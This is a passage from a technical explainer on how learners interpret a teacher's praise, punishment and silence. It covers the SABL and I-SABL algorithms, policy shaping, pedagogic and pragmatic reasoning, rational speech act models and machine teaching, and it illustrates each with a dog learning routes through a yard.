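For each situation, SABL stores a probability for every action, all equal at first. It takes the most probable action, waits for a response, multiplies each probability by the matching entry in the table, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the trainer responds more than once to the same action, only her last response counts, so she can correct a mistaken response. Silence means she did not respond in the two seconds before the next rat appeared. A learner in a yard, with no rats to mark the time, would need another way to decide when a response was overdue.

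Loftin and colleagues find a flaw in having a reward-maximising learner treat silence as a numerical reward. Suppose Fido's owner mostly stays silent when Fido does well, so the modeller counts silence as a reward of 0.5. Fido gets a biscuit, worth 1, for a right action, then repeats the action four times while his owner stays silent. His average reward for the action drops from 1 to 0.6, and he may abandon it for another, although all five responses suggested that it was right. The SABL learner, by contrast, becomes more confident in the action with every silence.

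### Working out the teacher's habits

SABL needs values for μ⁺ and μ⁻ before training begins, but people differ in how often they stay silent, and their rates are rarely known by then. If SABL is given the two rates the wrong way round, it treats silence after its mistakes as approval. Assuming equal rates avoids this error, but SABL then learns nothing from silence.

A learner can interpret silence better by using its record of past feedback. Suppose explicit feedback has already shown Fido what to do on several tiles. He can count how often his owner was silent after right and wrong steps on those tiles, then use these rates to interpret her silences on tiles where he is still unsure. The Inferring-SABL (I-SABL) algorithm uses this approach.

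There is a circularity to overcome, since the learner needs the target policy to estimate the habits and the habits to estimate the policy. I-SABL uses *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for problems in which one unknown depends on another. It begins with a random guess at the target policy. Under that guess, each past action was either right or wrong, so the learner can work out how well every possible pair of silence rates, from 0 to 1, explains the responses it received. It then makes a new guess, choosing for each state the action with the highest score:

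score(a) = α(n⁺ − n⁻) + βn⁰.

Here n⁺, n⁻ and n⁰ are the numbers of rewards, punishments and silences that have followed action a in that state. The new guess changes which past actions count as right, so the learner recalculates the habits and repeats the process until its guess stops changing.

The formula comes from taking logarithms of the probabilities in the table. This turns a product over the whole history into a sum with a separate part for each state, so the learner can pick the best action for each state separately instead of searching through whole policies. Apart from a factor that both weights share, α is the logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε, and β is the logarithm of the corresponding ratio for silence, averaged over all pairs of silence rates, with pairs that fit the record better counting more.

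For example, suppose that under Fido's current guess, ten of his past steps were right and ten were wrong. Nine of the right steps earned a biscuit and one met with silence. Two of the wrong steps earned a scolding and eight met with silence. With ε at 0.05, α is about 2.9 and β is about −1.6, so each silence counts about half as much as a scolding. If he has turned left twice on another tile and got no response, left scores −3.2 there and any untried action scores 0, so he will try something else, even though his owner has never responded to anything he did on that tile.

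Some explicit feedback is essential. If his owner never responded at all, Fido could guess that everything he had done was right, infer that his owner is silent when satisfied, and take the silence as confirmation. He could confirm the guess that everything was wrong in the same way, so the algorithm could settle on either. Loftin and colleagues expected strategy inference to help mainly after explicit feedback had accumulated, and with human trainers, I-SABL outperformed SABL only late in training.

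The model also assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first and then only occasional ones as the dog improved. Another let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, and punished mistakes later. For both trainers, silence suggested a mistake early in the session but later became neutral or even a sign of a correct response. I-SABL estimates a single pair of rates from the whole history, and that pair may not fit any part of it. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the model.

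The target policy also has to stay the same. In the earlier example, a father praises every act of sharing for a month and is then silent after one. Suppose his daughter began with an open mind and thinks silence is sixteen times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. With ε at 0.05, three praises are enough to keep her more than 99% sure that sharing is right, even after the silence. She would carry on sharing, which is sensible if he was distracted, but not if he has decided that she is old enough to keep some things for herself.

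### What the learner believes before the first lesson

So far each tile has been a separate problem, because Fido began with all 2,592 policies equally likely.

Alternatively, the learner can consider only the policies that would be best under some reward function the teacher might have. Ho and colleagues tried this with a second version of their learner. They considered worlds in which every tile is worth −1, 0 or +1 and worked out the best policies for each, which left 398 policies. The learner gives a higher starting probability to policies that are best in more of these worlds.

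With a prior like this, feedback on one action also changes the learner's beliefs about others. Suppose Fido is in the middle of a long straight path, with a gate at the left end and the house at the right. He is sure that his owner wants him at one end or the other, and thinks both equally likely. He takes a step to the right and gets a biscuit. With the sigmoid model, his belief that he should go right rises from 0.5 to 0.88 on *every* tile of the path, including those he has never visited. With a prior that treats each tile separately, it would rise only on the tile where he got the biscuit. The toddler who was scolded about the chair relied on a similar link between actions to conclude that the counter was also forbidden.

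The gain can be large in a big environment. Loftin and colleagues tested their algorithms on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, which has far too many policies to list. They assumed that the trainer wanted the learner to reach one of 48 goals while avoiding neither, one or both of two kinds of obstacle. This gave 48 × 4 = 192 reward functions, and they calculated the best policy for each before training. With so few policies to consider, I-SABL did not need expectation-maximisation. It considered three types of trainer, who usually respond to everything, mainly reward or mainly punish, and kept a probability for each of the 576 combinations of trainer type and policy. With a simulated trainer of the first type, I-SABL identified the right policy after an average of 44 steps, about 39 of which drew an explicit response. A learner that treated each tile separately could not have covered 225 tiles with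 39 responses. However, the simulated trainer always taught one of the 192 policies and gave feedback according to the model that the learner assumed.

A prior over rewards can also start the learner off in the wrong direction. Suppose Fido can imagine nine things his owner might want at the gate end of the path and only one at the house end, and considers all ten equally likely. He starts with a belief of 0.1 that he should go right, so he goes left, toward the gate. A full-strength punishment raises this belief only to 0.45, and he keeps going left until a second one raises it to 0.86. His initial preference for the gate came from how he happened to list the possibilities, not from any evidence.

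It is worse if the list leaves out what the teacher wants. An owner might want Fido to patrol the path from end to end, which no single destination would explain. The patrol policy then has a prior probability of zero and stays at zero whatever feedback she gives, so Fido will settle on the destination that best fits her responses. The prior over all policies rules out less, but each policy gives one action per tile, so none can produce a patrol unless Fido's state also records which way he is heading.

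The choice of prior also affects how the learner should act while it is still unsure. On each tile, Ho and colleagues' rule picks the action with the highest total probability across the policies. If the prior treats the tiles as independent, these actions together form the most probable policy. If it links them, they may form a policy that the learner considers impossible, because every candidate policy can differ from the chosen action on at least one tile. The learner can instead follow the single most probable policy, which is the estimate that Loftin and colleagues define for SABL. This keeps its behaviour coherent but ignores the other candidates, even if together they are more probable.

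In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people taught the learner with the uniform prior more successfully than the one that considered only 398 policies. Generalising may have offered little benefit in a yard of nine tiles. The rewards people have in mind may also be simpler than arbitrary numbers on tiles. If an owner thinks in terms of "path" and "flowerbed", feedback about one flowerbed should apply to every flowerbed, but a prior that assigns each tile its own reward does not link them.

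### Feedback alongside the learner's own rewards

Unlike Fido so far, a robot or a child usually has rewards of its own, and has to combine what it learns from them with what it learns from the teacher. Najar and Chetouani distinguish methods by where the teacher's advice enters the learning process, which can be the reward function, the estimated values, the policy or the final choice of action. Maximising the teacher's rewards puts the advice in the reward function, which is how reward cycles arise.

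*Policy shaping*, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, combines the two sources when the learner chooses an action. Loftin and colleagues describe it as the closest existing method to their own. In its feedback model, a teacher's "right" or "wrong" is accurate with a fixed probability C, and silence says nothing about her policy. If each state has a single right action, the weight of an action is therefore

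(C / (1 − C))^Δ,

where Δ is the number of times the teacher has called it right minus the number of times she has called it wrong. This is what SABL would conclude if the silence rates were equal and ε were 1 − C. The learner then multiplies these weights by the probabilities it has learned from its own rewards.

Suppose Fido likes flowerbeds, and from experience alone would go into the garden with probability 0.8 and take the path with probability 0.2. His owner, whose C is 0.9, praises him once for taking the path. This multiplies the path's weight by 9, from 0.2 to 1.8, while the garden's stays at 0.8, so he now takes the path 69% of the time. After a second praise he takes it 95% of the time. Because praise changes only these weights and is not itself a reward, he gains nothing by circling back for more. But he has to trust his owner's judgment over his own, because enough praise will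 outweigh any preference he is less than certain of.

### Praise as a comparison

All the learners above ask whether an action matched the target policy. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start instead from the idea that a person who gives a signal is choosing between options, and is more likely to choose the one that stands for a better outcome. They apply the idea to demonstrations, corrections and several other kinds of signal as well as to feedback. When a teacher rewards the learner, she in effect chooses what it has just done. When she punishes it, she chooses what she had expected it to do. If r(ξ) is the total reward of the learner's behaviour ξ under the teacher's reward function, and ξ′ is the behaviour she expected, then

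P(reward) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k[r(ξ) − r(ξ′)])).

The curve is the same sigmoid as before, but a difference in rewards replaces the feedback, and k now measures how reliably the teacher chooses the better option. The learner applies Bayes' rule to reward functions instead of policies, so what it learns on one tile can carry over to others.

At the first tile, the path has a value of 0.729 for Fido and the garden has a value of about −0.41. If his owner expects him to go into the garden and he takes the path, the probability that she rewards him is 76% when k is 1 and 99.7% when k is 5. If she expects him to take the path and he goes into the garden, the probabilities are 24% and 0.3%, respectively. If he takes the path as she expects, she is as likely to punish him as to reward him, because the expected and actual actions have the same value.

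That last result is implausible for an owner with a well-behaved dog, but it captures something the other models miss. People may praise a beginner for an attempt that they would criticise in an expert. An action-signalling learner would take that praise as evidence that the attempt was exactly right and repeat it. A learner that treats praise as a comparison concludes only that it did better than the teacher expected. To conclude more, it needs to know what she expected, and therefore what she believed about it before it acted.

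## What changes when teacher and learner reason about each other?

Suppose Fido's owner can respond to each step he takes with "great", "good" or "no", and she says "good". A literal learner takes this as mild approval. But she could have said "great" if she thought the step was the best one available, and Fido can learn something from her not saying it. To do so, he has to assume she chose her response by predicting what he would conclude from it. A teacher who chooses feedback this way is a *pedagogic teacher*, and a learner who assumes the feedback comes from such a teacher is a *pragmatic learner*.

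Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, describe a similar case with a complicated toy. Tim pulls one knob, the toy squeaks, and he stops. If he pulled it just because he likes the squeak, the toy may do many other things. But if he is showing a child how the toy works, he would have shown her a second function if there were one, so she can be fairly confident that there isn't.

This reasoning is circular because Tim should choose what to show based on what the child will infer, and she should draw her inference based on how he chooses.

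### Teaching with examples

In 2014, Shafto and colleagues turned this circle into a pair of equations. A teacher wants to convey a concept c and chooses data d, such as a few labelled examples. If T is the teacher's probability of choosing the data and L is the learner's belief after seeing them, then

T(d | c) ∝ L(c | d)^α

L(c | d) ∝ T(d | c) × P(c).

In the first equation, the teacher favours data that would lead the learner to the right concept. The second is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice probabilities as the likelihood. The exponent α sets how strongly she favours the most helpful data. At α = 0 she picks at random among the true examples, at α = 1 she picks each example in proportion to the belief it would produce, and as α grows she comes to use only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 throughout.

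One way to solve the equations is to guess how the teacher chooses examples, work out what a learner would conclude, work out how a teacher would choose given those conclusions, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The usual starting guess is that the teacher picks at random among true examples. Shafto and colleagues stress that their theory concerns the solution, and that people may reach it without reasoning about each other's reasoning in this way.

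In a small example, a concept is an unbroken stretch of a line with three positions, which gives six possible concepts. The teacher labels two of the positions as inside or outside, and she wants to teach the stretch that covers the whole line. If she marks the two ends as inside, only that concept fits, so a naive learner is certain of it. If she marks the middle and one end as inside, two concepts fit, and the learner's belief in the right one is 1/2. She chooses each pair in proportion to that belief, so the three pairs have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and she marks the two ends half the time instead of the third expected from a random choice. A learner who knows this will believe in the whole line a little less after seeing either of the other pairs, so on the next round the teacher marks the two ends 54% of the time.

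### The teaching games

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In the first, 18 students saw a rectangle on each of several boards and marked two points per board to help someone else guess the rectangle. The computer labelled each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that inside points should go in the rectangle's corners and outside points just beyond its edge. After adjusting for the area of each region, 87% of the inside points were in corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle.

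Other students had to guess a rectangle from labelled points. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw rectangles with those points near the corners. A comparison group of 29 students, who chose their own points to ask about, did not. The two groups saw different points as well as being told different things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of believing that a teacher chose the points.

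The second experiment tested teachers and learners separately. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 lines of varying length and chose three to show somebody what the collection was like. Random sampling would mostly produce three medium lines, but under the model the most likely choice is one short, one medium and one long. Nearly half the students chose that combination. Another 84 people then saw three lines and rated how likely other lines were to belong to the same collection. Some saw lines chosen by teachers and others saw random ones. Within each group, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and told the others that the lines were random. People who thought a teacher had chosen the lines judged a narrower range of lengths likely to belong, whichever lines they saw. The model also correctly predicted how the four conditions would rank by breadth of ratings.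 Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that learners take a teacher's intention into account.

In the third experiment, 30 students taught how three variables cause one another by choosing two variables to switch on. The model's predictions correlated with the students' choices at 0.96 when two variables caused the third, 0.94 for a chain, and 0.97 when one variable caused the other two. These fits are close, but each correlation covers only the six possible pairs of choices. Learners who thought a teacher had made the choices were also more likely to interpret ambiguous results as the model predicts, although the comparison group leaned the same way in one of the two ambiguous cases.

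Across the first and third experiments, learners who had already played the teacher showed all seven effects that the model predicts for learners, while those who had not showed only four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a teacher from scratch is demanding, and that people who have just taught can draw on their memory of the choices they made. If so, the model describes practised learners better than new ones.

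Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, tested the idea with harder concepts. They asked 39 people to teach rules for strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", by writing examples that did or did not fit. They programmed a literal learner, a teacher that predicts the literal learner's conclusions, and a pragmatic learner that assumes its examples come from that teacher. Each learner had to pick one of three similar rules. The pragmatic learner generally did better, and in one comparison it chose the right rule with probability 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the literal learner. But when α was 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues had used, the two did equally well. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may favour helpful examples more strongly than this value implies. People also mislabelled 6.6% of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank warn that such errors could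 be particularly harmful to a learner that assumes the examples were chosen to help.

### The same equations for words

Researchers studying language arrived at almost the same model. Frank and Goodman introduced the *rational speech act* model in 2012 to explain how people understand more than the literal meaning of a word. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) presents their original example, in which a speaker uses a single word to refer to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. On hearing "blue", a literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the circle could have identified it with the word "circle", whereas no single word identifies the blue square. At a power of 1, the speaker says "blue" for the blue square half the time and for the blue circle a third of the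 time, so the pragmatic listener's probability for the blue square rises to 60%.

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, write the general rule for a speaker who wants to convey a meaning m with an utterance u as

S(u | m) ∝ exp(α [log L(m | u) − cost(u)]).

The listener again applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice. If every utterance has the same cost, the speaker's equation reduces to the teacher's, because e^(α log L) = L^α. The cost term lets a speaker prefer short or easy utterances to slightly clearer ones.

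The two traditions begin and end the reasoning differently. Shafto and colleagues start from a teacher who picks true examples at random, and repeat the reasoning until nothing changes. The rational speech act model starts from a literal listener, who knows only which words are true of which things, and usually stops after one or two rounds. The number of rounds is the *recursion depth*. A literal learner has depth 0, a learner of depth 1 reasons about a teacher who expects a literal learner, and so on.

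### Putting feedback in place of examples

To apply the model to Fido, replace the data with feedback f and the concept with the target policy π⋆, and condition every term on his state s and the action a that he has just taken:

T(f | s, a, π⋆) ∝ L(π⋆ | s, a, f)^α × e^(−α cost(f))

L(π⋆ | s, a, f) ∝ T(f | s, a, π⋆) × P(π⋆).

P(π⋆) is what Fido believed just before the feedback. Conditioning on the action matters because Fido chose the action himself, and his owner chose only the feedback. He can learn from her saying "good" instead of "great", but not from the step being upwards. He also needs a separate set of probabilities for each action, since "good" after a step up evaluates a different action from "good" after a step right.

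This approach puts evaluative feedback into equations that other people built for examples and words. None of the experiments above used rewards or punishments, so their results support the idea that people reason this way when they teach by example, but only suggest that they might do so with praise and blame. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a survey of such models, does include some applications to non-linguistic signals, such as the comparison model of praise by Jeon and colleagues.

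If the owner can only answer "right" or "wrong" and always answers truthfully, she never has a choice of what to say. A pragmatic Fido therefore concludes exactly what a literal one would, however deep the recursion goes. The recursion can change his conclusions only when more than one response would be acceptable.

The owner has such a choice when she can give biscuits for right steps, has no punishments, and may stay silent after any step. Suppose Fido thinks his step is equally likely to be right or wrong, and she stays silent. At depth 0, her silence leaves his belief that the step was right at 1/2. A pedagogic owner gives weight 1 to a biscuit for a right step and weight 1/2 to silence, so she stays silent after a third of right steps and all wrong ones. Her silence lowers his belief to 1/4.

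Loftin and colleagues had to give their learner the trainer's silence rates or have it estimate them from past feedback. In this model, the rates follow from the responses available to the owner. If she can also scold, and does so as readily as she gives biscuits, silence is uninformative again. If she dislikes scolding enough to give it a quarter of the weight, silence lowers Fido's belief to 1/3. The prediction depends on her being a pedagogic teacher, and an owner who is silent because she is looking at her phone will mislead him.

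### What "good" comes to mean

The example at the start of this section needs a more detailed target than a policy, which specifies only one action per state. Suppose each step is best, acceptable or wrong, and Fido considers the three equally likely. "Great" is true only of the best step, "good" of the best or an acceptable step, and "no" only of a wrong step. The power is 1 and all three responses take the same effort.

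A literal Fido who hears "good" rules out "wrong" and divides his belief equally, so his belief that the step was the best one is 1/2. A pedagogic owner predicts this. For the best step, "great" would give him a belief of 1 and "good" a belief of 1/2, so she says "good" with probability

(1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3.

For an acceptable step, "good" is the only true response, so she always says it. Fido's belief in "best" at depth 1 is therefore

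(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4.

The same two steps apply at every depth. If Fido's belief is x, the owner says "good" for the best step with probability x/(1 + x), and Fido's next belief is x/(1 + 2x). The reciprocal of that is 1/x + 2, so each round adds 2 to the reciprocal of his belief.

| Recursion depth | Chance that the owner says "good" for the best step | Fido's belief in "best" on hearing "good" | Average chance that he infers the right status |
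|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 83% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 89% |
| 3 | 1/7 | 1/8 | 92% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first row assumes the owner picks at random among true responses. The last column gives the probability that the learner infers what the teacher wants to convey, averaged over everything the teacher might want to convey. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) proposed this measure of successful teaching.

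The largest change comes between depth 0 and depth 1. Before the owner spoke, Fido gave a probability of 1/3 to having taken the best step. "Good" raises this to 1/2 if he is literal and lowers it to 1/4 if he is pragmatic. In the sigmoid model of literal learning, mild praise is weaker evidence than a biscuit but still favours the action. For a pragmatic learner, the same praise is evidence that something better was available, which could lead Fido to look for it. Further rounds of reasoning only strengthen this conclusion.

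They do so slowly. Fido needs a depth of 49 before his belief falls to 1%. With a power of 2, the owner cares more about being understood, and Fido's belief falls from 1/2 to 1/6, 1/38 and then 1/1,446 in three steps.

The result that "good" ends up meaning "not the best" also depends on the other assumptions. Suppose the owner finds lavish praise embarrassing, which halves the weight of "great". When Fido hears "good", his belief that the step was the best one then falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then 2/7, but never below 1/4, however deep the reasoning goes. Or suppose the owner isn't embarrassed, but Fido is already 90% sure that the step was the best one and gives the other 10% to "acceptable". On hearing "good", his belief falls only to 81% at depth 1 and never below 80%. He is so likely to guess correctly that the owner has little reason to avoid the milder word, and at a power of 1 she goes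 on using it for the best step 44% of the time.

### When the reasoning settles down

The teacher's and learner's repeated reasoning about each other does settle, though this is not obvious. The reason is easier to see in a table of the probabilities, with a row for each response and a column for each thing the teacher might mean. With an even prior, equal costs and a power of 1, the learner's step divides every row by its total and the teacher's step divides every column by its total. Repeating these two divisions is known as *Sinkhorn scaling*. Yang and colleagues used this link to study what they call *cooperative inference*, in which the teacher's choice of data and the learner's conclusions depend on each other.

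Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) proved in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* that the process converges for a table of any shape, as long as no row or column is all zeros. Earlier work had covered only square tables. Wang and colleagues wrote about concepts and data, and one of their examples has the same structure as "great" and "good". But the proof is about tables of non-negative numbers, so it also applies to feedback when there is a single response to a given action. Non-square tables matter here because an owner usually has a few responses and a great many possible targets. Even after the process converges, Fido can't be certain which policy the owner wants, because three responses cannot separate 2,592 policies.

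The limit of the process can depend on its starting point. In the mild-praise table, only one pairing gives each status its own true response: "great" for best, "good" for acceptable and "no" for wrong. Wang and colleagues show that entries outside such a pairing don't affect the limit, so Fido could start by assuming that his owner says "good" for 1% of best steps or for 99% of them and reach the same limit.

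Now suppose that the owner sometimes gets carried away and says "great" about an acceptable step, and give this entry a weight of 0.01 where a true response has 1. There are now two possible pairings, because "great" could go with acceptable and "good" with best. Multiplying the entries in each pairing gives 1 for the usual one and 0.01 for the other, a ratio of 100. Wang and colleagues call this a *cross ratio*, and neither division changes it, since dividing a row or a column affects both products equally. The final table must therefore have the same ratio. If p is the final probability that "good" means acceptable, then

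(p / (1 − p))² = 100,

so p is 10/11, and Fido's belief in "best" on hearing "good" settles at 1/11, or about 9%. With a weight of 0.1 it would settle at about 24%.

Teacher and learner will rarely start from exactly the same table, so it matters how much a small difference changes the outcome. Wang and colleagues show that the limit changes continuously with the table, so a small enough change in the table has a small effect. But they also note that the effect can exceed any fixed multiple of the change. In the example, raising one weight from 0 to 0.01 moved Fido's final belief by nine percentage points.

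With an uneven prior, the divisions must make the column totals match the learner's beliefs. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) uses this version of the scaling and applies it over several rounds of teaching. After each example, the learner updates its beliefs and both sides rebuild the table. This would suit a series of answers about the same step, but planning feedback over many steps is harder because Fido's next action depends on what he has just concluded.

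Powers other than 1 change the result considerably. Each time the teacher chooses, she raises every entry to the power α, which raises the cross ratio to the same power. In the example with the excitable owner, a power of 2 raises the cross ratio from 100 to 10,000 and then to 100 million, and Fido ends up certain. A power of 0.5 lowers it from 100 to 10 and then to about 3, until "great" and "good" mean the same thing. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that 1 is the critical value for tables of this type, where every word applies at least slightly to everything. If some entries are zero, part of the meaning survives, as in the original mild-praise example, where a power of 0.5 leaves Fido's belief in "best" at 1/4.

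So thinking harder about each other can make two people understand each other less well. Other researchers had conjectured that each round of the rational speech act model improves communication. Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that what improves is

G = H + α × (expected usefulness),

where usefulness is log L(m | u) − cost(u), and H measures how random the speaker's choice of words is once the meaning is fixed. They treat randomness as a saving of effort, because choosing exactly the right word takes work. The listener's step never reduces expected usefulness, but the speaker's step may give some of it up for the sake of ease. The value of G never falls and has an upper limit, so it converges at any power. This argument also carries over to feedback, with the owner as the speaker, though whether a real owner saves effort by praising at random is another matter.

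### Why something has to be fixed at the bottom

The equations alone do not determine what each response means. Suppose Fido and his owner both take "good" to mean the best step and "great" to mean an acceptable one. Her usage fits his interpretation and his interpretation fits her usage, so both equations are satisfied. They would also be satisfied if both took a shock to mean "right" and a biscuit to mean "wrong". If the two start with no shared meanings, so that every entry in the table is the same, the divisions leave the entries equal, and no amount of reasoning will give the responses a meaning.

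Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that their equations generally have several solutions, and that the starting distribution selects one. Examples provide a natural starting point, because a point is either inside the rectangle or outside it. For words, the starting point is the dictionary meaning. For feedback, it can be a literal learner's feedback model, whether that is a pair of sigmoid curves or a table of silence rates. Biscuits and shocks also have an advantage over words. A biscuit is pleasant and a shock is painful before any teaching, which makes it easier for both teacher and learner to guess that the biscuit means approval. A whistle lacks this advantage, so the owner would first have to establish what it means.

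The choice of starting layer also determines how much the recursion changes. If a full reward and a full punishment are the only two responses, each row and column of the sigmoid model's table already adds up to 1. With an even prior and a power of 1, Fido's conclusions then stay the same no matter how long he reasons about his owner.

A small difference in the first layer can also change every later one. If Fido starts by assuming that his owner picks at random among true responses, as in Shafto and colleagues' model, his successive beliefs on hearing "good" are 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 instead of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6. Both sequences have the same limit, but anyone who stops after a round or two has to say which version they are using.

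### How many rounds?

In a normative model, stopping at any particular depth of reasoning needs a justification. If both sides are known to each other to be rational, and each knows that the other knows this, there is no obvious place to stop, and the solution of Shafto and colleagues is the natural one. But each extra round takes more computation. A learner should also reason only as deeply as its teacher does, or it will read unintended hints into her answers.

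The evidence on how many levels people use when reasoning about each other comes from language and games. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) notes that most work on human communication has looked at literal listeners and those one level above them. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) allows at most two levels, citing evidence from 2004 that players of strategic games rarely use more.

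Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted models to data from an experiment by Vogel and others in which people heard a word such as "glasses" and chose which of several faces it referred to. One face had glasses and a hat, one had glasses and a moustache, and one had only a moustache. "Hat" would identify the first face uniquely, so "glasses" probably means the second. The standard model fitted best at depth 1, with a power of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.98, and the fit got worse as the depth increased. But a modified model, in which speakers also prefer words they use often, did almost as well at depth 5, with a power of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.97. It is hard to conclude from this that people reason to a depth of one, because the estimated depth depends on which model is fitted.

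Mild praise shows the same difficulty more simply. At depth 1 with a power of 2, Fido's belief on hearing "good" is 1/6, and his owner says "good" for one in five of the best steps. Both figures are unchanged at depth 2 with a power of 1. An experimenter who saw only these responses could not distinguish a keen teacher with a shallow model of her learner from a less keen teacher with a deeper model. Varying the prior or the set of responses might tell them apart.

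Another approach lets the depth of reasoning vary between individuals. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats the number of rounds as a budget that a modeller can estimate from an agent's behaviour. This works because the recursion gives a usable answer after any round. Applied to feedback, this approach would have Fido learn how many rounds of reasoning his owner does while learning what she wants, much as the I-SABL algorithm learns a trainer's silence rates.

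Deep recursion may also be unnecessary when teacher and learner share a goal as well as a vocabulary. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) argues that people planning a task together can often resolve an ambiguous signal by asking what would make sense for the joint plan. If Fido and his owner are both trying to get him home before it rains, and the only alternative to his last step was a longer route, "good" is very unlikely to mean that he should have taken the longer route.

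## How should feedback be planned over a whole course of teaching?

So far, Fido's owner has chosen each response to shape what he believes about the step he just took. But her response also affects what he tries next, and so what she can comment on. Accurate feedback on his last step may be a bad choice if it leads him to repeat that step forever.

### Punishing a fairly good choice

Suppose she wants Fido to lie down somewhere while she cooks. Each place has a score for warmth and a score for how far it is out of her way. The spot by the stove, A, scores (1, 0), the rug, B, scores (0.8, 0.6), and the porch, C, scores (0, 1). The value of a place is a weighted sum of its two scores, and Fido doesn't know the weights. She only cares about keeping him out of the way, so her weights are 0 for warmth and 1 for being out of the way. The stove is worth 0 to her, the rug 0.6 and the porch 1.

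Fido is a literal learner. He starts with a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight, and he treats each response as the place's value plus noise with variance 1. He always goes to the place with the highest estimated value. He happens to try the rug first and gets a response f. His prior and the response count equally, so he now estimates the rug's value at 0.5f. The other places share some of the rug's features, so his estimates become 0.4f for the stove and 0.3f for the porch.

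| Response on the rug | Stove (A) | Rug (B) | Porch (C) | Where he goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (truthful) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Stays on the rug |
| +1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Stays on the rug |
| −1 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.30 | Goes to the porch |

If his owner truthfully answers 0.6, he stays on the rug. Repeating the answer doesn't help, because all three estimates rise in proportion and the rug's remains the highest. An answer of 1.2 would correct his estimate for the rug to 0.6, but he would still never see the porch. An answer of −1 is false, since the rug is fairly good, but it sends him to the best place at once. She can then reward him truthfully there, and he stays.

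### Teaching as a decision process

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, treat the choice of responses as a Markov decision process in which the teacher is the one who acts. Its states are the possible histories hₜ of the learner's choices and her responses, each ending with a choice that she has not yet answered. Her actions are the possible responses. After each response the learner updates its beliefs in a predictable way and then makes its next choice, which may be partly random. The teacher picks responses to maximise

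V = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ Rₜ(hₜ)],

where E stands for the expected value, the sum runs over the number of steps she plans ahead, and Rₜ measures how well the learner is doing at step t.

A history grows with every exchange, but the learner's beliefs often summarise everything in it that affects later behaviour. The state can then consist of the learner's latest choice and current beliefs. In the kitchen example, the state is where Fido is lying, his estimates of the two weights and his uncertainty about them.

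Peltola and colleagues apply this to *multi-armed bandits*, in which a learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options. They set Rₜ to the true value of the learner's choice. The teacher responds after the choice and can't change its value, so that value doesn't affect her feedback. She scolds to influence what the learner does next, which is very different from the earlier models, where an action-signalling learner takes a scolding as evidence about the action it has just taken.

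The same reasoning can lead her to reward a bad choice. In one of the paper's examples, ten options lie along a line, with a low peak of value towards one end and a higher peak towards the other. The learner first tries option 6, which is worth rewarding only 6% of the time. A teacher who just reported the option's reward would almost certainly answer 0. The planning teacher answers 1, because this makes the learner more likely to try something near the higher peak.

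How far ahead an owner plans also matters. Suppose another owner wants Fido by the stove and can only answer +1 or −1. No single response on the rug will send him there. But if she punishes him on the rug and again on the porch, his estimates become −0.31 for the stove and −0.62 for each of the others, and he goes to the stove. An owner who looked only one choice ahead would have no reason to give the first punishment.

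### Working backwards from the plan

A learner that knows its teacher is planning can learn more from each response. Peltola and colleagues give it the feedback model

P(y | h, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(h, y; θ)),

where θ stands for the true weights, Q is the total value a teacher who knows θ can expect if she gives response y now and plans well afterwards, and β controls how reliably she picks the best response. The learner applies Bayes' rule to θ. To calculate Q it has to simulate the teacher's plan, which in turn contains a simulation of a literal learner. It is therefore a pragmatic learner with a recursion depth of 1.

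Suppose Fido considers the three places equally likely to be the target, and his owner can only answer +1 or −1. She looks one choice ahead and only cares whether he goes to the target. If the target is the rug, she answers +1 to keep him there. If it is the porch, she answers −1. If it is the stove, neither response will get him there, so she is indifferent and gives each half the time. When Fido hears −1 on the rug, his belief in the porch is therefore

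1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3,

and his belief in the stove is 1/3. He has also ruled out the rug. The literal learner goes to the porch as well, but believes that all three places are worse than nothing. The pragmatic learner has drawn no false conclusion, because it never took −1 as a measurement of the rug's value.

The conclusion depends on details of the teacher's plan. If an owner who wants Fido by the stove cares about the value of the place he goes next, she will answer +1, since the rug is warm and the porch is cold. Only an owner who wants him on the porch would then answer −1, so Fido can be certain that −1 means the porch. But if the owner plans two choices ahead and counts success as his reaching the target, the two punishments described above become worthwhile for a target by the stove, and −1 leaves the stove and the porch equally likely. A learner can therefore misunderstand a perfectly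 rational teacher by being wrong about the teacher's aims or how far ahead the teacher plans.

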